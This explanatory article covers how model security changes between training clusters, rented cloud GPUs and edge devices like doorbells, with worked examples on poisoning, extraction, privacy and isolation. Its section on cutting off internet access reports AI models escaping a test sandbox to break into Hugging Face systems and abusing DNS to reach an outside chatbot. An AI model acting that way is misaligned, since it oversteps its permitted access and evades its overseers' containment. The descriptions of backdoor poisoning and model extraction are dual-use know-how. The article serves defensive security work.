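# How the security of a machine learning model changes between the training cluster, the public cloud and the edge device

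## Where a model is trained, where it runs, and who can attack it there

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a computer has learned from examples. Learning the weights, or training, usually takes place on a training cluster, a private group of servers that one organisation controls. Inference, or running the trained model on new inputs, often happens elsewhere, either on hardware rented from a cloud company or on an edge device, such as a phone, camera, vehicle computer or microcontroller, that runs the model where the data is produced.

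*SoK*, a survey of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that moving inference to the device shortens delays, lets the service work without a network connection and improves privacy because the data stays with the user. It also puts the model file on hardware that strangers own, which changes who can reach the model and what they can do to it, and leaves less memory, time and electricity for defence.

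### One classifier on four kinds of hardware

The running example is a small image classifier from *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021), a standard test suite for very small devices. The model classifies a 96 by 96 pixel picture as "person" or "no person". Its training pictures come from a public photo collection and count as "person" when somebody fills more than 2.5% of the frame. The finished file is 325 KB, and the model is right about 86% of the time. The benchmark was designed with smart doorbells in mind, so the example assumes that a doorbell company trains this model and sells it in several products.

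Training clusters are now built from servers such as NVIDIA's DGX B300, which has eight GPUs. A GPU is a kind of accelerator, a chip suited to neural network arithmetic. Each of the server's GPUs has 288 GB of memory, 2.3 TB in all, and the server draws 14.5 kilowatts. The person detector would take up a small fraction of one GPU, while the largest models are spread over thousands. The company owns the machines, decides who may log in, patches the software and can stop a job immediately.

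When training ends, the company fixes a version and packages it as a file for release. For small devices the packaging usually includes quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. For example, if all the weights lie between −1 and 1, engineers can reduce a 32-bit weight of 0.4137 to 8 bits by storing the whole number nearest to 0.4137 × 127, which is 53. The device reads this back as 53/127, or about 0.4173. The stored weight takes a quarter of the space but is off by 0.0036, so the device runs slightly different numbers from the ones that training produced. Quantisation can also make the model much faster. On the ESP-EYE, a small camera board, an 8-bit person detector needed 0.66 seconds per picture against 2.3 seconds at full precision, according to *Edge Impulse* (2022), which describes a development platform for such boards.

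The camera in the company's cheapest doorbell only takes pictures, and a rented GPU classifies them. A typical GPU for this is the L4, which NVIDIA rates at 24 GB of memory and 72 watts. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), rents out machines with up to eight L4s. A customer who needs less can rent one-eighth of an L4 with 3 GB of memory, according to AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025), and other customers may use the rest of that GPU. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS manages the building, the hardware, the host operating system and the virtualisation layer, which is the software that divides a physical machine among customers. The customer patches the guest operating system and its own applications, and configures the firewall. The doorbell company can withdraw a faulty model by stopping the machine. AWS can also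 stop the machine, and its staff have physical access to the hardware.

A second product does the work in an app on the customer's phone. Google's Pixel 11 Pro has 12 or 16 GB of memory, Google's own Tensor G6 processor and a separate security chip. Recent phones generally have an accelerator too. Memory is plentiful at this scale, and heat is the tighter limit. According to Wccftech, a hardware news site, a phone can shed about 6 watts of heat, a twelfth of the L4's rating, before it becomes uncomfortable to hold. The user has physical possession of the phone. Google promises seven years of operating-system and security updates in *The Pixel 11 series*, and the doorbell company updates the app, but the user can put off installing either.

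The most expensive doorbell classifies the pictures itself, on a microcontroller, a single chip that combines a modest processor with its memory and storage. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the benchmark's reference board as having 640 KB of memory, 2 MB of storage and a 120 MHz clock. The board has no accelerator, and an L4 GPU has about 37,500 times as much memory. The person detector alone takes up a sixth of the storage, and the camera, network and update software have to share the rest. Banbury and colleagues describe TinyML as a field that runs inference on less than a milliwatt of power.

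An edge device such as a doorbell is unguarded, and anyone with a screwdriver can take it home. Maintenance is also looser. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) observe in *SoK*, a survey of edge AI, that end users may have to provision and maintain wearables themselves, and that keeping models current across many unlike devices is much harder than on central servers. The company can publish a new version, but an offline doorbell will keep running the old one. The company can also revoke a device's credentials, but Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that this cuts off future updates and keys without recovering weights that someone has already copied.

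### What there is to protect

The weights are the most obvious asset, since they cost money to produce and a competitor could use them. The training data may be private, and some attackers try to work out from a model's answers whether a particular photograph was in it. The user inputs, in this case pictures of whoever comes to the door, are also an asset. So are the model's correct behaviour and its availability, since the doorbell can't detect anyone when its battery is flat.

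Oesch and colleagues argue that these security goals are independent. An attacker can fool a model with a doctored image even when its weights are perfectly protected, and an official release can contain a hidden fault. Similarly, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that cryptography can hide the training data throughout training, but the finished model may still leak some of it through its answers.

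Moving a model to the device can help one security goal while hurting another. If a doorbell camera classifies images itself, a cloud operator never sees the pictures, but every buyer receives the model's weights. Local inference alone doesn't keep the pictures private either. In 2021 hackers got into 150,000 live customer cameras from Verkada, which ran AI on the cameras, without needing to attack a model. Oesch and colleagues blame the lack of basic protections such as strong, unique passwords and proper network controls.

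Attack and defence papers on on-device inference focus on different threats. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with misleading inputs, but none of the defence papers did. The review covers only work on on-device inference, though, and there is a large general literature on misleading inputs.

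### What an attacker knows, and two ways to make a model fail

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and structure, for example from copying the detector's file off a phone. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, for example by holding a cardboard cut-out in front of the doorbell and listening for the chime. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as knowing the structure but not the weights.

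The difference matters most for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the model answers wrongly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the detector multiplied the brightness of each of its 9,216 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, added up the results, and reported a person when the total was above zero. Changing every pixel by one brightness step makes no difference that a human can see. If each pixel is made brighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about 1. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can change every pixel in the harmful direction and move the total by about 92.

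Real networks are more complicated than plain sums, but white-box attackers exploit the same effect by calculating how each pixel influences the error. Black-box attackers have to estimate that influence from many queries or build the image against a different model, and an image built that way often fools the target too. The alteration can also be physical. In one of the cases NIST collects, researchers fooled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

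An adversarial example exploits a weakness that training left by accident, whereas a backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker adds deliberately and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. A detector with a backdoor might do well on every test picture and still report "no person" whenever a yellow sticker is in view. An attacker can plant the backdoor during training, by adding pictures that carry the sticker and the wrong label, or after the model is released. Huang and colleagues describe someone extracting a traffic-sign model from a phone app, altering it, reassembling the app and later triggering the backdoor with marks on real signs.

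### Who the attackers are

Oesch and colleagues sort attackers on edge devices into four profiles, roughly by the access that each one needs:

- **Input access.** The attacker chooses what the sensor sees and observes the outputs that the device gives by design.
- **Software control.** The attacker controls an application, the operating system or a driver, but not the hardware-protected area, if there is one.
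- **Device capture.** The attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power draw or radio emissions, and try to disturb the chip so that it miscalculates.
- **Laboratory access.** The attacker can also strip the chip's packaging and place probes on its wiring.

The profiles cannot be ranked strictly by strength. Some attackers can disturb a chip from software, without touching it, and a thief who has the device does not automatically control its protected area. A profile is also of little use unless it specifies the attacker's resources. Oesch and colleagues want any security claim to state how many queries, captured devices and traces the attacker gets, and how much time and equipment. A trace is one recorded measurement of a side channel, meaning unintended leakage through signals such as power draw or timing.

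In the cloud, the hardware operator and another tenant on the same machine are also potential attackers. A supplier of data or code can do damage wherever the model runs, because the fault is in the release before anyone signs it. A device that checks signatures will therefore accept the model as genuine. Oesch and colleagues treat this kind of attack as a separate scenario.

| Attacker | Training cluster | Rented cloud GPU | Phone | Microcontroller |
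|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input access | Little, before release | Anyone who can send a request | The user, or whoever controls what the camera sees | Anyone in front of the sensor |
| Software control | Intruder or insider | Intruder in the customer's system | The user, or malware | Intruder who exploits the firmware or update process |
| Device capture | Insider or burglar | Data-centre staff | Any buyer or thief | Any buyer, thief or passer-by |
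| Laboratory access | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Well-equipped buyer | Well-equipped buyer |
| Cloud operator | No, if the cluster is private | Yes | Only for data the app uploads | Only for data the device uploads |
| Another tenant | No, if the cluster is private | Yes, on shared hardware | No, though other apps share the phone | No |
| Supplier of data or code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The device-capture row changes most from left to right. To reach the hardware in a cluster or a data centre, an attacker has to get past guards or find a job there, but they can simply buy the doorbell. One unit may be enough, because all the devices running the same release (the fleet) share the same weights, and white-box access to one helps an attacker mislead the rest.

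### Protected hardware, and evidence of what is running

Some defences rely on hardware isolation, hardware attestation or both. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area that the operating system cannot read or change. Many Arm processors use TrustZone, which divides the processor into a secure world and a normal world. In a doorbell with TrustZone, the secure world could keep the key that decrypts the weights while the normal world runs the camera and the network connection. An intruder who takes over the normal world can then request classifications but cannot read the key.

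In attestation, a device's hardware signs evidence of what software it is running. The company's server might send the doorbell a fresh random number. The doorbell's chip signs a reply containing that number and a fingerprint of the installed software, and the server releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint is on its approved list. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old reply. However, the evidence only describes the device at the time of the reply. Oesch and colleagues note that a correct model in storage does not prove that a later inference used it.

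Neither mechanism protects captured devices in general. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a design that should let a verifier reject forged results from microcontrollers with a small version of TrustZone. It follows the usual threat model for that hardware, which excludes side channels, induced faults and invasive modification. Its guarantees are meant to hold against an attacker who controls the software, but not against one who attacks the chip physically. Many microcontrollers have no TEE, which is why Huckelberry and colleagues leave attacks on TEEs out of their survey.

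### Costs that come once and costs that recur

A defence built into training costs the owner something once per release. In adversarial training, for instance, engineers generate adversarial examples and train the model on them with the correct labels. The cluster does the extra work. The released file need be no larger, and a hundred thousand doorbells run it at the same speed as before. (It is not quite free afterwards, because such models tend to lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs, as NIST notes.)

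A defence that acts during inference takes extra time and energy on every input and every device. One such defence might classify each picture five times, with different random noise added, and take the majority answer. On the Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, another board that *Edge Impulse* covers, a single 8-bit person detection takes 0.75 seconds, so five would take about 3.8. *MicroNets* (2020) reports that, among models of similar design on microcontrollers, delay grew in proportion to the number of operations while power hardly depended on the workload, so five passes would use roughly five times the energy. A doorbell that classifies one picture a second makes 31.5 million inferences a year, and a fleet of 100,000 makes more than three trillion, and the defence adds time and energy to each of them.

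On a rented GPU, that overhead mainly adds expense and delay. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists power, chip area and heat as limits on edge inference, and a company cannot remove those limits by spending more once the doorbell is installed. Some defences fall between these two cases. Attestation adds overhead at start-up or when a key is due, and secure boot, which lets only approved software start, is mostly included in the price of the chip.

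There are therefore strong reasons to do as much as possible on the cluster. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise the microcontroller literature as showing that adversarial training and built-in hardware protections remain practical, while masking (splitting secret values into random shares so that measurements reveal less) and TLS (the standard encryption for internet connections) do not. They are probably too pessimistic about TLS, since compact versions do run on microcontrollers, and Huckelberry and colleagues say that the trade-off between secure networking and on-device inference is largely unexamined. What the cluster can do in advance is also limited, because training can change how a model responds to a doctored picture but cannot stop anyone from reading the weights out of a storage chip.

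## Protecting the training cluster

An attacker who tampers with the person detector on the training cluster reaches every customer at once, through the company's own signed release. The cluster also holds things that never ship, including the training pictures, the full-precision weights and models still in development.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can tamper with training without breaking into the cluster. In data poisoning, the attacker plants altered examples where a developer is likely to collect them, such as on public web pages. Researchers used to express the amount an attacker must control as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage soon becomes more than an attacker could plausibly plant, which made large models look safer.

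Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, though some of the smaller models got half or double that. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. They counted an attack as a success if perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

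The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German, and the other made a chat model comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. In the chat experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

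The figure of 250 comes from a very simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones, and more complicated behaviours might need more examples. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the safety training that normally follows. All the models were language models, so the figure can't be applied to a 325 KB image classifier. Even so, a developer of either kind of model probably should not take comfort from a high percentage of clean data, which was 99.9998% for the largest model tested.

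A cluster has enough computing power to screen every example before training. The gibberish in this experiment would be easy to filter out, but a careful attacker could write poisoned documents that read normally. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has the advantage of moving second, since the attacker must commit to the poisoned examples before anyone inspects the dataset or the finished model. They also cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a hidden response without showing that response in the training data, so a search for suspicious text can't rule out this kind of backdoor.

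The doorbell company could also keep provenance records that list each picture's origin, who labelled it and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. It could then detect any later change to a picture. If a contributor turned out to be malicious, it could delete that person's pictures and retrain, which is cheap for a small detector and very expensive for a large language model. The records don't show whether a picture was already poisoned when the company received it.

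Accuracy tests before release are a weak check on backdoors, even if the company runs many of them. In the follow-up experiments, the poisoned models behaved normally even when the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester would have to enter the trigger itself to expose the backdoor. More training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but a doorbell's owner could not do this because it requires a cluster.

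### Packages and job schedulers

A training job typically depends on many software packages written by strangers, and each one runs with the job's permissions. A malicious package could therefore read the weights, change the training pictures or send out passwords. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists examples of such attacks, including one in March 2024 during which PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, suspended new accounts and projects. For well-defended clusters, RAND recommends keeping an inventory of all installed software and, at a stricter level, letting only approved programs run.

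Clusters also have a job scheduler, which accepts programs from users and distributes them among the machines. Anyone who can submit a job can therefore run any program they choose. Ray, a popular open-source framework for AI workloads, accepted jobs without any login because its developers expected people to run it only on closed networks. Public vulnerability databases list the missing login as a flaw. The developers dispute that, so they issued guidance on safe configuration instead of a patch.

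Many users did not follow the guidance. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), by two Oligo researchers, describes a second campaign by a different group. This group submitted jobs to servers that were reachable from the internet, then used Ray's own scheduling features to run its software on every machine in the cluster. It mainly mined cryptocurrency. To avoid notice, it used only about 60% of the processors and disguised its programs as system services. On one machine Ray's dashboard showed GPU use at 0% while the hidden miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory.

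One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also took database passwords, and one server gave them access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the attackers could have stolen proprietary models, but don't claim that they did. Someone with this much access could also have altered a model or its training data. The group was also difficult to get rid of. When GitHub closed its account on 17 November 2025, the group opened another within two hours.

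Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in making the threat look large. Its count of more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers includes decoys set up by researchers, and it had confirmed only some of the rest as vulnerable. However, nobody disputes how the attack works, and a simple remedy, a firewall and a login in front of the scheduler, would have blocked the entry route that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe.

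### Keeping the weights inside

For large models, the weights are often the main thing to steal. RAND reports that at least one leading model, perhaps two, had already leaked beyond recall by 2024. It interviewed 32 experts and drew up five cumulative security levels. The first two consist of basic precautions and good commercial practice, and the second still does not try to stop insiders. The other three are more demanding:

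| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing traffic | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

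RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Organisations must plan for it years ahead because it affects how they construct their buildings and what hardware they buy. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Some thought SL3 was enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

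Insiders are hard to stop because some of them need to work with the weights. Anyone who can open the file can copy it, so SL3 gives even authorised staff only narrow interfaces. These need careful design, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight. SL3 also requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, so a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice or a colleague's stolen account. RAND would let at most 20 people make full copies, and would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each one.

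A limit on outgoing traffic helps even after an attacker has got in, because it slows the theft. Copying 1 TB of model weights over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes. One of RAND's examples is a server that can send out only 400 KB an hour, and at that rate the same copy would take about 285 years. RAND also suggests annual caps of 1% of the size of the weights for certain interfaces at SL3 and 5% for all connections together at SL4.

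The thief may not need the full terabyte, though. If the model stores 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy is a quarter of the size and may still work well. Part of a model may also be useful, so RAND recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file's size.

| What the thief needs | No cap (10 gigabits a second) | 5% of 1 TB a year | 1% of 1 TB a year | 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
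| Full copy, 1 TB | 13 minutes | 20 years | 100 years | 285 years |
| 4-bit copy, 250 GB | 3 minutes | 5 years | 25 years | 71 years |
| Effective size, 100 GB | 80 seconds | 2 years | 10 years | 29 years |

Exceptions for staff can undo much of this protection. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each have a quota of 1 GB a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Extracting a terabyte through one account would take 83 years, but someone who controlled all 50 could do it in 20 months.

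The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether traffic caps are practical. A yearly cap equal to 5% of a 1 TB model's size allows about 1.6 KB of traffic a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 400 tokens a second for the entire site, which is far too little for a popular chatbot. Strict caps therefore suit training and research clusters much better than servers that handle public requests.

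Caps on outgoing data also don't protect small models. At 400 KB an hour, a thief could copy out the person detector in 49 minutes, and the company already sells a copy in every high-end doorbell. A cap on the detector's cluster would mainly slow down the theft of the training pictures. Know-how can take up even less data than a small model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques behind a model, some of which a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal.

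### Cutting off the internet and stopping jobs

Some developers now go further than capping traffic. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models reach the internet during training. The company was responding to intrusions by its own models. In July, a research model had got past the isolation around a security test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

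OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its new security arrangements in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts what each model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary separates the cluster from the internet. OpenAI keeps testing these layers by having teams of its strongest models try to get out.

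The company also built a central switch that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the switch itself fails. The decision can take much longer. On 20 September a model in training had used a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address lookup system, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. That is still far faster than the doorbell company could act on an offline doorbell.

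### What the weights reveal about the training data

An attacker can use the released model to try to work out whether a particular example was in the training set, without breaking into the cluster. This is called membership inference. Suppose the company trained the detector on pictures from customers' doorsteps, and someone wants to know whether a certain household took part. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on slightly better than new ones. If the detector gives one picture of the doorstep a score of 0.999 for "person", and similar new pictures usually get about 0.93, the first picture is more likely to have been in the training set. Stronger attacks train many imitation models, some with the picture and some without, to learn how including it changes the results.

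White-box access on a device makes this attack easier. A doorbell that only chimes reveals a yes or a no, and a cloud service can round its scores, limit queries and keep a log. But someone who has copied the weights can compute exact scores for as many pictures as they like without anyone noticing. They can also inspect the model's internal calculations, although it is less clear how much that adds. According to theoretical work from 2019, under simplifying assumptions, the exact error on an example already contains everything useful for the attack.

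Differentially private training limits this leakage in advance. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each picture, which is a list of numbers describing how a small change to each weight would affect the error on that picture. It then averages the gradients over a batch of pictures and adjusts the weights. The private version adds two steps:

1. **Clipping.** If a picture's gradient $g_i$ is longer than a chosen limit $C$, the program scales it down to that length: $\bar{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min(1,\ C/\lVert g_i \rVert)$. With $C = 1$, it divides a gradient of length 5 by 5 and leaves one of length 0.4 alone.
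2. **Noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the total, and only then takes the average.

Clipping limits how much any one picture can affect the model, and the noise hides what is left. The result is a guarantee about the whole training procedure $M$. For any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one picture, and any set $S$ of possible models,

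$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ mean stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. The formula also limits membership inference. If the attacker wrongly flags at most 1% of the pictures that were not in the training set, at $\varepsilon = 1$ they can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of those that were. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is almost 3,000, and the formula sets no useful limit at that error rate. Known attacks usually succeed much less often than the formula allows, which is why developers still use values like 8.

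The differential privacy guarantee covers anything that anyone can compute from the weights, so it still holds if someone copies the file, measures the chip in a laboratory or queries the model a million times. It also holds after quantisation, as long as engineers do not use private pictures to tune the quantised version. It adds no work for the device. The guarantee does not hide the weights, and it weakens quickly when one household supplies many pictures, because $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to their number. For the same reason, it gives no useful bound on the effect of an attacker who plants 250 poisoned examples.

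The main drawback of clipping gradients and adding noise is lower accuracy. Take a model with 300,000 weights, a batch of 1,000 pictures, and $C$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1. After averaging, the noise on each weight is only about 0.001, but the noise vector across all the weights has length 0.55. The averaged gradient can't be longer than 1 and is usually much shorter, because the gradients for different pictures partly cancel. Larger batches help, and a cluster has the computing power to process them. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind reached 81.4% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where ordinary training of similar networks gets about 95%. Accuracy tends to fall most on rare cases, because clipping reduces the influence of the unusual examples from which a model would learn them.

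### Training on the devices themselves

Federated learning trains a model without collecting customers' pictures. Each phone or doorbell trains the current model briefly on its own pictures and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a central server averages into a new version. The company cannot screen the data, because it never sees a picture or a label. Many systems also use cryptography to hide each device's changes, so that the server can compute only their total. This protects customers, since an individual change can reveal a lot about the pictures behind it, but it also makes a malicious contribution harder to spot. An attacker who buys a doorbell can train its model on mislabeled pictures of yellow stickers and multiply the resulting change so that it outweighs the honest ones. The server can require every change to stay below a maximum size, much like clipping, and can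 add noise to the total. These measures limit what one doorbell can do, but they work less well against someone who controls hundreds. Training also uses the device's memory and battery, so the method is much more practical for phones than for microcontrollers.

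## Running the model on a public cloud

The company's cheapest doorbell sends its pictures to a model on a rented GPU, where the cloud provider's staff and other customers (tenants) are potential attackers. The doorbell's users still have only black-box access to the model.

### Neighbours and operators

Cloud companies separate tenants mainly with virtual machines and containers. A virtual machine has its own operating system and runs on the virtualisation layer, or hypervisor. A container is lighter and shares the host's operating system with other containers. In July 2025, *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, described a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs on many AI services. A malicious customer could use the flaw to take full control of the host machine, then steal or alter the models of every other customer on that hardware. Wiz had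 reported a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before. It recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, rather than relying on containers alone.

Attackers have since broken into a large public cloud through GPU software. On 6 December 2026 NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, said that someone had exploited an NVIDIA driver flaw to get into a container. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, and some customers' virtual servers had contacted outside addresses. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) reports that NHN logged the first attempt on 29 November. The company has not named the flaw or confirmed any data theft.

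Virtual machine isolation also fails, though less often. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a flaw that exposed host memory in a live service run by the hosting company Vercel. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a host takeover that began with flipped bits in GPU memory. Renting a whole machine avoids sharing it with other customers, but costs more than renting one-eighth of an L4 GPU.

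A customer can also learn about a neighbour's workload without breaking in. NVIDIA can split some of its larger GPUs into partitions, each with its own share of the processor and memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies partitions on the GH200, which closely links a CPU and a GPU. When a program on this GPU has read a block of CPU memory 256 times, the hardware signals the driver to move the block into the GPU's own memory. All partitions share that driver, so a busy neighbour delays the move. By timing the delays in their own partition, the researchers could identify which language model a neighbour was running with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the length of its prompts to within about five tokens on average.

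NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share the link between the processors. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't need a shared link. The attack reveals neither prompt text nor weights, so it would do the doorbell company little harm, but it shows that the partitions are less separate than they look.

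GPU memory can also hold data from the previous tenant. When a job ends, software marks its memory as free, but the contents remain until something overwrites them. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits found that on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, one program could read what another had left in the chip's fast local memory, and used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. The flaw did not affect NVIDIA's chips, but any provider that reuses GPUs has to make sure their memory is wiped between customers.

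Even an honest operator can be a risk, because an intruder may gain its privileges. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes 16 days of unauthorised activity at Brev, an NVIDIA service through which customers use cloud GPUs. The keys open customers' virtual machines, but the investigation found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

### Copying a model through its answers

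Users of a cloud service never receive the model file, but they can learn a little about its weights from each answer. The simplified detector described earlier adds up 9,216 weighted pixels. If the service returned the exact total, an attacker could send pictures that each have a different single pixel lit, work out one weight from each answer, and have the whole model after 9,216 queries.

Real networks are harder to reverse-engineer. An attacker usually sends the model many pictures, records its answers and trains an imitation on both. The imitation will have different weights, but it may be good enough to sell or to help build adversarial examples that also fool the original.

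Attackers can sometimes recover part of a large model exactly. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of $h$ numbers, $x$, into a score for each of $V$ possible tokens:

$$z = Wx,$$

where $W$ is a table of $V \times h$ weights. There may be 100,000 possible tokens but only a few thousand internal numbers, so the score lists can vary in only $h$ independent ways. An attacker who collects slightly more than $h$ full lists can therefore work out $h$, and can recover $W$ up to a change of coordinates. In 2024 a team led from Google DeepMind did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that had made the scores recoverable.

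A cloud service can make its model harder to copy by returning "person" or "no person" without a score, which makes each answer much less informative. It can also limit how many pictures each customer submits. If a usable imitation needed a million labelled pictures, one doorbell account limited to 1,000 a day would take 2.7 years to collect them. An ordinary household would rarely notice that limit.

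Logging helps detect extraction because the queries tend to look unusual. A camera at a front door would rarely send thousands of pictures that differ by only a few pixels. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, however. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three AI companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have caught little. A central service can still compare accounts, looking for shared payment details or similar questions, and block the whole group.

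None of these defences works on a model that attackers can run on their own hardware, such as the detector in the most expensive doorbell. For its query limits to protect anything, the company has to keep a better model only on its servers.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Query limits don't protect the model from the cloud provider, which has the model file on its own machine. Confidential computing tries to solve this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the cloud provider then runs the chip, the processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The customer still has to trust the processor maker.

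NVIDIA has published few details of its version, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works on the H100 from patents, open driver code and experiments. The design assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system and hypervisor, read its memory and intercept traffic between the CPU and the GPU. It does not cover someone who opens the GPU's packaging, and it can't prevent the operator from switching the machine off. With an Intel processor, the doorbell company would go through these steps:

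1. The company starts a confidential virtual machine. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypt the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, so the host's administrators can read only scrambled data.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the registers from the host, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations still returned values, and NVIDIA has not publicly explained what they all do.
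3. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 keys in all on an H100. To send a picture, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in ordinary memory, where the GPU collects and decrypts it. Both sides keep a count of messages, so a replayed message fails the check.
4. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine, and the GPU signs one on its firmware and settings. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU's signature traces back to it. A verifier checks that the certificates are genuine and still valid, then compares the fingerprints in the reports with approved values.
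5. If everything matches, the company's key server releases the key to the model file. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

Attestation adds little delay at start-up. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attesting the CPU and GPU together took about 1.2 seconds, excluding network delays, on a server with an H200, the H100's successor.

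Many companies manage their cloud software with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside the confidential virtual machine. If the last step releases the key to the whole machine, the administrator can take it. Their design attests the application separately and releases the key only to that application, which adds about 15 milliseconds. It also disables the tools for copying the application's memory.

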